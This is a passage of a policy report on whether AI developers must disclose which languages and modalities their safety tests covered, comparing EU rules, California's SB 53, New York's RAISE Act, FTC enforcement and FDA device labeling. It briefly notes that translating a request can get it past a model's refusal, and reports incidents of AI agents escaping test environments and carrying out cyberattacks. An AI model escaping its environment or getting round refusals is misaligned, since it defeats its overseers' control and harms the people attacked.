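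#### Models that count as "similarly safe"

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is similar to one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no foreseeable new way of causing harm, and no known difference in abilities, behavior or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

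A developer might release a new version that scores the same as the last one on English benchmarks but is much better at Polish. A developer that knows about the improvement has to consider whether people could now misuse the model in Polish, but one that tested only in English may not know of any difference, and the new version then qualifies. The code calls for a safety margin to allow for missing information and measurement errors, which should count against relying on English alone, but it gives no method for setting a margin for a language without any results.

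A developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. Developers that have done less to look for differences between languages may find it easier to avoid both the outside check and the publication.

#### When new evidence appears

The code deals better with later discoveries. A developer has to update its Model Report when new developments materially undermine the external validity of its tests. If researchers showed that a model's safeguards against helping with weapons failed in Swahili, the developer could not keep relying on English results. It would have to reassess the risk, record the change in a log and send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. OpenAI keeps a similar change log for GPT-6 Astra, but makes it public.

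### Everyday chatbots

Neither set of rules applies very well to the invented claim about self-harm in English and Swahili. A general chatbot does not become a high-risk system just because some people use it to talk about suicide. The Safety and Security chapter always requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions public mental health only as an example of something to consider when looking for further risks. A developer could reasonably decide that ordinary conversations about self-harm do not meet the definition of systemic risk, because older and weaker models can also handle them badly.

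That leaves the general documentation duties, which don't require safety results for each language. Developers' voluntary disclosures are thinner on everyday harms too.

One new rule does apply to everyday products, and it requires effective safeguards rather than disclosure. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus bans companies from putting on the market AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to make such material, as well as others that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

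The ban does not mention languages either, but a safeguard hardly seems reliable if it blocks a request in English and fulfills the same request in Hungarian. A company that had tested its image generator only in English would have little evidence to show an investigator that its safeguards work in other languages. Companies therefore have a strong reason to test in every language their customers use, even though the law does not require them to publish anything about those tests.

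### Who can read each document

The AI Office sees much more than the public or business customers do. Meta's summary for Muse Spark is an example of the training content summary in the last row.

| Document | The public | Business customers | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | Yes, through the EU database, with exceptions for security | Yes | Yes |
| Technical file of a high-risk system | No | No | Yes, including bodies that protect fundamental rights if they need it |
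| Model documentation | Only if the developer chooses | The parts meant for them | AI Office, on request |
| Model Report | A summary, if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The same summary | AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards from the public summary of a Model Report. The AI Office receives the report without these cuts, except any that national security law requires. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar division for biology tests, but the code does not separately provide for publishing the list of tested languages.

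### Enforcement and possible clarification

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so the rules now apply in full to the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but not to many older ones still in use.

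The AI Office's ability to notice that safety testing left out a language depends partly on its staffing. When the code appeared in 2025, the experts who led work on its safety chapter recommended enlarging the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. The Omnibus now requires the office to have adequate resources but gives no number.

The EU could settle most of the uncertainty without changing the law again. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems could state that "main characteristics" include the languages of the test data, and that any accuracy figure must be accompanied by a list of the languages it covers. The simplified form for smaller companies could have a field for both. For general-purpose models, the code's signatories already have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The task force could agree that when developers record how their tests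 differ from real use, they should always list the languages and modalities they didn't test.

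## What California law and US consumer protection law require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike the EU AI Act, it expressly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish the languages a model supports, but they do not have to disclose the languages in which they tested for safety. US consumer protection law has no rule about languages, but it can apply to this gap because it bars companies from making claims their evidence doesn't support.

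### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. Section 22757.12 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation).

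| Subject | What the report must include | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Languages the model supports | Languages in which the developer tested it |
| Modalities | Output modalities the model supports | Input modalities, and which modalities the developer tested |
| Use | Intended uses and general restrictions | Whether the tests resembled those uses |
| Catastrophic risk (large developers only) | Summaries of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The number, origin and language of the test items, and who graded the answers |
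| Everyday harms, such as bad advice about self-harm | Nothing | All tests and results |

A model that accepts speech and photographs but answers only in writing has one output modality, text. Its developer could comply without disclosing that people can speak to the model or whether anyone tested it with speech. The EU's documentation rules cover inputs, but the public does not see those documents.

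The law also doesn't define "supported." A developer could list only English even if its model answers in 100 languages. A company in Nairobi would then learn only that Swahili is not officially supported.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk that a chatbot will give dangerous advice to one Swahili speaker after another would not meet this definition.

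In the law's findings, legislators called for "standardized, and objective reporting." But the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers also narrowed the bill in response to opponents, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

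A developer can include the required information in a system card instead of a separate report. If the card gives test results without naming a language, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does, that omission alone does not violate SB 53.

Developers may redact parts of a report to protect security, public safety or commercial secrets, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule covers only information removed from the report, so it does not require a developer that never wrote down its test languages to explain the omission.

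### When "low risk" could be misleading

Suppose a large developer's transparency report lists 40 supported languages and calls the risk from biological weapons "low", but doesn't mention that the developer ran all its tests for that risk in English.

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The rating might be correct, so the state's Attorney General would probably argue that it was misleading rather than false, because a reader who sees 40 languages and one rating will assume that the rating applies to all 40. The developer could rely on an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, though an honest but careless belief would not be enough.

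Whether the statement was reasonable depends largely on why the developer considered the risk low. Testing only in English is defensible if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, but much less so if it had the knowledge and refused to share it, because a translated request might get past the refusal. This method is well known, so the developer could hardly claim not to have thought of it.

The developer's case would be even weaker if an employee had warned that the model answered the same requests in Swahili. It would be much stronger if the developer had written "low, based on tests in English" in the report, because readers could then see what the rating covered.

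Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, the Attorney General might never learn that the tests were only in English. The information might have to come from an employee, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty if they do.

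### New York's version

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, but she considered it too vague and had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

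The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's disclosure rules. Developers must publish the supported languages and output modalities but, as in California, do not have to publish which languages or modalities they tested. The ban on misleading statements, its good-faith exception and the rules on redaction are also nearly identical, so the developer with 40 languages would face much the same arguments in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

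New York could close the gap more easily than California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write regulations, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these could include further publication requirements. The office could therefore require developers to list the languages and the input and output modalities of their risk assessments, if it decided that this would improve safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, so California would probably have to amend the law. Developers must post their New York reports on their websites, so a New York rule would also benefit readers elsewhere.

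### Evidence that fits the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Before a company makes an objective claim about a product, it needs adequate evidence, and that evidence has to support the claim as customers would reasonably understand it. "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" is an objective claim, unlike "our friendliest assistant yet," which is vague praise that no test could confirm. If the 99% claim appears beside a list of 40 languages, customers may reasonably think it applies to all of them.

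The FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, a company that sold facial recognition software. According to the FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), IntelliVision advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of images from around the world. It also told customers that photos and videos could not fool the software.

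The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims. Mondaq's *Face Value AI and Facial Recognition Technology Claims Draw FTC Scrutiny* reports that error rates differed between demographic groups and that the software ranked outside the top 100 in US government tests. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* explains that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company had made variants of those images. A developer could make a safety test look larger in the same way by rewording 30 Swahili requests ten times each and advertising 300 prompts.

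IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order 5–0. The order binds only IntelliVision, but it shows in detail what the FTC considers adequate evidence. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias, even by implication, unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The order also lists the records IntelliVision has to keep, and most of them have a close equivalent in a coverage statement:

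| Record the order requires | Equivalent for a claim about a chatbot's safety |
|---|---|
| Dates, methods and results of all tests | The same, with the model version |
| Source and number of images | Source and number of prompts |
| Source and number of different people in the images | Number of separate requests, not counting rewordings |
| Techniques used to change the angle, lighting or other features of images | Translation, rewording or conversion to speech |
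| Demographic and skin-tone information collected, if applicable | Language, dialect and modality of the prompts |
| Information that qualifies, calls into question or contradicts the results | Poor results in one language, or graders who disagreed |

The requirement in the last row prevents IntelliVision from keeping only the favorable tests. The company must produce these records within ten days if the FTC asks in writing, but it does not have to publish any of them, so its customers may never see them.

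The evidence a company needs also depends on how much it claims. IntelliVision claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias, so an overall accuracy figure could not have supported that claim. A developer that advertises a chatbot as "equally safe in every supported language" likewise needs results for each language, while one that claims only a refusal rate in English can rely on an English test.

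### The 2026 investigations

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

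On October 14 the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas concern potential consumer protection violations.

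On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had also sent demands to people at other AI companies (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC could use the marketing materials and safeguard records to compare what the companies told customers with what they had tested. The news reports do not mention questions about languages or modalities, and a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI asked for its public statements on accuracy, limitations and risks, along with any research on how consumers understood its products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*.

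States can also sue under their own consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports accusations of dangerous medical advice and harmful conversations with vulnerable users. SB 53 leaves out everyday harms like these. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. At that rate, the penalty for 100 violations would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, penalties under consumer law could be much larger than under the disclosure laws. A state would still have to prove its allegations.

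### How a coverage statement changes the legal risk

Suppose a developer advertises "safe support in 40 languages" for the chatbot in the earlier example, which it tested on self-harm in English and Swahili. It has no evidence for the other 38 languages. It could instead claim that the chatbot safely answered 1,990 of 2,000 typed English messages and 276 of 300 Swahili ones, and that it did not test the other languages. Its evidence would support this claim, and the developer would already have many of the records that the FTC required of IntelliVision.

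The same statement could increase the developer's legal risk if the developer kept the original advertisement, because a regulator could use the statement to show that the developer knew its advertised claim was too broad. An accurate table on page 80 of a system card is unlikely to excuse a misleading headline that every customer sees. If someone was harmed after using the chatbot in Hausa, the family's lawyer could also cite the words "not tested" as evidence that the developer knew about the gap and offered the product anyway.

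A bad test result could hurt a developer more than having no result. A developer that has measured a 50% failure rate in Hausa can't plausibly argue that it was unaware of the problem, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test. A duty to list untested languages would weaken the incentive not to test, because a developer that skipped Hausa would have to disclose that.

The FTC can subpoena a developer's test records even if the developer never states what its tests covered. The developer's safest course is to limit its advertising to what it has tested, or to extend its tests to cover everything it advertises. It could also avoid legal risk by making few specific safety claims and disclosing little about its tests. Rules against misleading claims do little to prevent this, so they cannot fully replace a duty to publish what the tests covered.

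## What medical device labels state, and whether the statements work

The FTC usually examines a safety claim only after customers have seen it, but makers of most AI medical devices must show US regulators, before the first sale, what a device is for and what evidence supports that use. Some of that evidence then appears in the labeling for doctors and patients. Device labels are therefore the closest working example of a required statement of what testing covered, although audits have found that the public documents often omit which people makers tested a device on.

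According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle-risk class, where a maker usually must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This route, known as 510(k), accounted for 96.2% of the 1,614 AI device authorizations that *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counted through June 2026. Because 510(k) compares a device with an older product, it does not always require a clinical trial.

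### How device law ties a claim to its evidence

The maker of a medical device declares its intended use, which is its general purpose, and its indications for use, which specify the disease, the patients and the setting. For example, a company that sells software to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults in hospital has to validate it for that purpose, under real or simulated conditions of use. If the software often misses pneumonia in people over 80, the company can improve it and test again, or limit the indications to people aged 18 to 80. The labeling must give doctors adequate directions for using the software safely for its stated purpose.

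US law generally allows a doctor to use the software on a nine-year-old, because the FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, not how doctors practice. The company may not advertise the software for children until it has the evidence and, usually, a new authorization. But under the FDA's rule on intended use, a device does not gain a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors use it in another way. The company still has to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and its risk analysis has to cover mistakes that users might make.

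A maker's duties therefore depend mainly on what it claims. If the same approach applied to chatbots, a developer that left Hausa off its list of supported languages could know that a million people use the model in Hausa and still have few duties to them beyond reporting incidents.

Like the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a product's intended purpose partly by the maker's sales materials. It also bans makers from suggesting uses beyond the purpose they had assessed. The instructions for use must specify the patient groups, the intended users and the device's performance. For implants and the highest-risk devices, makers must also write a public summary of safety and clinical performance.

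### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what makers of AI devices should submit for review and put in the labeling. The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it means recommended, not required.

The guidance is also still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority B-list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Some in the industry doubt that it is needed. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two large trade associations argued that it partly repeats existing guidance.

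The FDA recommends that the labeling describe the data used to develop the model separately from the data used to test it. For each, the maker should give the source, the study sites, the sample size and how experts determined the correct answer. It should also give the demographic makeup of the development data. It should report test results with confidence intervals and break them down by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race, by study site, and by the equipment that collected the data.

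Equipment matters because a model can learn to detect it instead of the disease. If every image of a melanoma in a dataset includes a ruler, for example, a model may learn to look for rulers, and it would then do well on any test set with the same flaw. The FDA therefore wants to know whether the test data were independent, such as data from entirely different clinics, and whether the maker kept them away from the people who built the model. Makers should also explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they sell.

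The number of patients a study needs from a subgroup depends on what the device's maker claims. If the maker makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, such as women over 70, the study needs enough of them to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, it needs only a "reasonable" number, so that the result has some meaning. A maker with no demographic data should explain why, and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

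The labeling should describe all known limitations, even those not serious enough for a formal warning. The FDA's example is training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know about this limitation when the model suggests the rare form as the diagnosis.

### Working through the example card

The guidance includes a sample public summary with a completed model card, for an invented program that screens adults for "Disease X". The program analyzes a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from any of four compatible machines. After a positive result, the doctor is meant to investigate further. The program also checks the quality of each recording and returns an error message instead of a result if the recording is unsuitable.

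The fictional maker tested the program on past records of 25,000 patients from five US health systems. A heart ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG showed who had the disease. Of the 5,000 patients who had it, the program flagged 4,200, a sensitivity of 84%. Of the 20,000 who did not, it correctly cleared 16,600, a specificity of 83%. It flagged 7,600 people in all, and 55% of them had the disease.

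The maker's success criteria required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for the share of positive results that were correct. The actual lower ends were 82.9% and 54.1%. Using the lower end meant the maker had to test enough patients to rule out poor performance, and could not pass on a lucky result from a few.

#### The same program in a different clinic

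The summary also explains the results in plain language. Among 1,000 patients, the program would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136. That assumes that 20% of the patients have the disease, as in the study. The share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

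In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the program would correctly flag 42 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 162. A positive result would be right about 21% of the time instead of 55%, although the program itself is unchanged. This percentage depends on the mix of cases, as a chatbot's overall failure rate does. But the summary gives the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, so the clinic can calculate the percentage for its own patients.

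#### Small groups

The summary reports sensitivity by race, age, ECG machine and hospital. The FDA left the subgroup confidence intervals blank because the data are fictitious, and told makers to fill in their own. The last two columns below are calculated assuming that 20% of each racial group had the disease.

| Group | Patients in the study | Sensitivity | Patients with the disease | Approximate 95% interval |
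|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 85.3% | 3,775 | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 82.9% | 680 | 80% to 86% |
| Asian | 1,575 | 83.9% | 315 | 79% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 84.1% | 150 | 77% to 89% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 81.6% | 65 | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 83.6% | 15 | 59% to 95% |

The sensitivities look almost equal, but the evidence is weaker for the two smallest groups, where the lower end of the interval is below the 75% that the maker required for the study as a whole. The study met its target overall but did not show that the program meets it for these patients.

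The sample had the same racial makeup as the people with the disease, which is what "representative" usually means. A representative sample can still include far too few people from a minority, since 0.3% of 25,000 is 75 people. A chatbot developer that samples real conversations has the same problem with rare languages. To get a reliable result for a small group, the developer has to collect more examples from that group than a proportional sample would contain, and report the group separately.

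#### What the example leaves out

The model card at the end of the summary includes a warning that the program's performance for patients under 40 may not be fully characterized, because only 10% of the patients were that young. That 10% is 2,500 people, but the card has no similar warning about the 75 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Someone who reads only the card would not learn about them, because the subgroup results are elsewhere in the summary.

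The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications cover patients over 22 without mentioning pacemakers. The maker could therefore sell the program for use on people it had left out of the test. The card states the exclusion, but a busy cardiologist might read only the indications. Separate results for men and women are also missing, although the FDA recommends them and the study included about equal numbers of each.

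The summary reports a sensitivity of 87% on data from the two hospital networks where the maker developed the program, and 84% in the later study. But a table comparing the program with an older product, which had a sensitivity of 82%, uses the 87% figure. The table therefore shows a lead of five percentage points, while the later study supports only two.

Readers also can't tell how independent the later study was. The maker trained the program at "Hospital A" and "Hospital B" and tested it at sites A to E, but doesn't say whether sites A and B are those same hospitals.

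These are small faults in a draft example, and the FDA may correct them. But if the regulator's own example contains them, device makers will probably make similar mistakes, even when they fill in every heading in good faith. Someone has to compare the claimed use with the tested population line by line, which is part of a device reviewer's job but is nobody's job for most AI system cards.

### A sentence for missing evidence

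US drug labels have a section on use in children. If a company has not shown that a drug is safe and effective in children, the rules generally require the label to state that safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients "have not been established." If the evidence is missing only for younger children, the statement gives the age. The company must include it even if it never intended the drug for children, so a doctor who finds no mention of children in the label knows that something is wrong.

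On a drug label, "have not been established" can mean either that nobody has tested the drug in children or that it failed a trial in children, unless the label goes on to describe the trial. A chatbot's coverage statement could avoid this ambiguity by listing "not tested" and "tested with poor results" separately.

Device labels have no equivalent sentence. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, point out that the labeling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. They examined the indications of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list as of November 2024:

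| What the indications state about age | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 565 | 59.6% |
| All ages, or adults and children in general | 102 | 10.8% |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 4.4% |

Most of the remaining devices were for adults only. A pediatrician cannot tell from most indications whether anyone tested the device on children. About 80% of the devices whose indications did not include age were for radiology. Age may matter little for some of these, since some only process images, but nobody outside the company can tell which ones.

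None of the public documents for the 102 devices for all ages listed a registered clinical trial, so Zapotoczny and colleagues could not verify that the makers had included children in validation. The makers may have tested the devices on children in unregistered studies, but the labels do not show it. Similarly, a chatbot may support 40 languages without its documentation showing which of them the safety testing covered.

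Even a simple word like "pediatric" needs a definition. The FDA's device center counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday. By that definition, 116 AI devices were indicated for pediatric patients, but 74 of them were only for people aged 18 or over. "Supports Arabic" could mislead in the same way if the developer tested only the formal written language and customers speak Moroccan Arabic.

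### What the public summaries contain

For most authorized AI devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence, and several teams have checked what these summaries include. The newest review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), found that 3 of the 1,357 devices authorized through December 5, 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes. The team searched published studies and the trial registrations linked from the summaries, so it could have missed unpublished work. A device can be accurate without a trial showing that it helps patients, but authorization usually doesn't mean that this benefit has been proven.

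*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. Only 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes an earlier audit of 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023, in which only 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, so reporting has probably improved. The devices in both audits predate the FDA's draft guidance, so these figures can't be used to judge whether the guidance made a difference.

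Most summaries give no demographic information about the patients, but audits differ on the exact share. It was 77.9% in the audit of 692 devices and 95.5% in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which also found no reported assessment of bias for 91.3% of devices. The teams covered different sets of devices and may have counted partial information differently.

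Researchers also describe patient groups more often than they report results for them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. In 392 of them (72%), the researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race. Only 83 (15%) included results for any such group, and 77 of those also gave the group's size. A requirement to "describe the test data" might therefore lead many developers to list the languages they tested, but few to report results for each one.

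The problem also exists outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan had complete demographic information for tests of the software by itself. The public documents for 16 of them gave only the number of cases.

One of the Japanese products does show what a breakdown by equipment can reveal. The software looks for nodules in the lungs, and its maker reported results for scanners from four manufacturers:

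| Scanner | Sensitivity | False alarms per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Canon | 69% | 1.3 |
| Philips | 67% | 1.5 |
| GE | 65% | 2.0 |
| Siemens | 69% | 2.9 |
| All together | 67.7% | 1.8 |

Sensitivity hardly differs, but doctors with Siemens scanners would dismiss more than twice as many false alarms as doctors with Canon scanners. The test had only 232 cases, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, a hospital with Siemens scanners would want to know about the difference before buying, and could not have learned of it from the overall figure of 1.8.

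Reviewers may have seen information that is missing from a public summary. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that the FDA publishes less than makers submit, partly because of confidentiality. The audits therefore measure what doctors and patients can learn, which is what matters for a public coverage statement. They are weaker evidence about whether regulators ignore differences between groups.

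Free-text summaries also make such audits slow. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* used a language model to extract the number of test sites from the summaries of 130 devices, and the model agreed with human readers for 82% of them. Fixed fields for the number of sites, or the number of prompts in each language, would let a regulator find every missing number without interpreting prose.

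### Whether the statements change what people do

There is much less evidence about how labels affect readers than about what labels contain. The FDA says research has demonstrated that a model card can increase users' trust and understanding, but more trust is not always an improvement. A doctor who trusts the program more with pacemaker patients after reading the Disease X card has drawn the wrong conclusion. An effective card would lower trust in the program for uses that it lists as untested.

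Lui and Wang hypothesize that dense technical summaries may look complete while making it hard to see what is missing. They call for studies of how clinicians, patients and purchasing committees interpret these summaries. They also propose that each summary state plainly which populations, sites and devices the maker did not assess, and the resulting limitations.

A study of this kind would not be expensive. Researchers could give clinicians the Disease X card and ask whether they would use the program on a patient with a pacemaker. Half would get the current card, which has the exclusion in a list, and half would get a version with "Not tested in patients with pacemakers" directly below the indications. With about 175 clinicians in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45% in the share willing to use it. The study would measure stated intentions rather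 than behavior in a clinic, but a sentence that doesn't change even intentions is unlikely to work on a busy ward.

If a device maker relies on labeling to control a risk, the FDA may require it to show that users can find the information and apply it. A chatbot developer could test its coverage statement the same way, for example by asking ten business customers whether the product is suitable for a Swahili helpline and counting how many find the answer.

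Experience with drugs suggests that people will still use a product they need when its label says evidence is missing. Doctors often prescribe drugs that are not approved for children to children, sometimes because no approved alternative exists. Knowing that the evidence is missing, they can at least choose the dose more carefully and watch the child more closely.

The sentence on drug labels also did not produce enough pediatric trials by itself, although it had long shown doctors where evidence was missing. So in 1997 Congress offered companies six months of extra protection from competition for carrying out studies in children that the FDA had requested. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 let the FDA require such studies for many new drugs. For languages with few paying customers, a disclosure rule may need similar support, such as public money for test sets or a duty to test the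 most widely used languages.

### Less detail for decision support and health records

Two recent US changes favor shorter statements. On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals. Some of this software is not legally a device if professionals can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the revised guidance seems to favor the information most relevant to a decision over detailed labeling, to avoid overloading readers. Developers may also have more freedom in how much they disclose about their algorithms.

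Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health records software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including intended use, training data and validation. In December 2025, the office responsible for certification proposed removing this "model card" requirement to reduce the burden on developers.

Too much information on a label is a problem. The full outline of the FDA's model card for devices includes headings for computing resources and intellectual property, and few doctors will read all of it before using a device. Regulators who want to shorten a label could first cut the description of the model's architecture and keep the list of untested uses, which a doctor can act on immediately.

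### Which parts carry over to general-purpose models

The device system works best for a product with one use. The Disease X program receives a recording of fixed length and gives one of three outputs, and an ultrasound shows whether the output was right. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is. It also has no defined patient population, so nobody can define a representative test for it in general.

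The FDA has not yet settled how to handle medical devices based on generative AI. As of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorized any, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it gave RecovryAI's patient-facing product a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but does not authorize a sale. In August FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The law firm adds that generative AI raises new questions about validation and the limits of intended use.

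The FDA is also considering competency-based evaluation, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterward. If it does, coverage statements will matter more, because more products will reach patients before anyone has tested every use.

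The link between a claim and its evidence is easier to apply to AI than the idea of an intended use for the whole product, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A safety claim about such a model can still be as narrow as a device's indications. For example, "Does not give instructions for self-harm in typed Swahili" specifies a risk, a modality and a group of users, so a developer can test the claim and a reader can see its limits. The FDA's rule about subgroups also applies well, since a developer that makes no specific claim about Swahili could still report results from a small Swahili sample as tentative.

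Most of the information a device label should contain about test data also has a direct counterpart in AI safety testing, and it takes little effort to disclose. Study sites correspond to the places the prompts came from, and ECG machines correspond to modalities and apps. The FDA is also interested in whether test data were independent. Developers could report this too, but few system cards address it in detail. Excluded patients correspond to prompts the developer removed before the test, for example because a translation was poor or a language detector gave a low-confidence result. Removing these prompts may be sensible, but users will still send similar messages.

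Much of a device label's credibility depends on premarket review, in which an FDA reviewer can ask for missing results by sex or refuse an indication that the evidence does not support. Chatbots have no such review, so the developer usually decides alone what its tests have shown. If a law required a coverage statement without such a review, regulators would need some other way to check it, such as comparing a random sample of published statements with the developers' test records each year. The audits of device summaries suggest that regulators should also check for blanks, since much information is missing even from documents that a regulator publishes.
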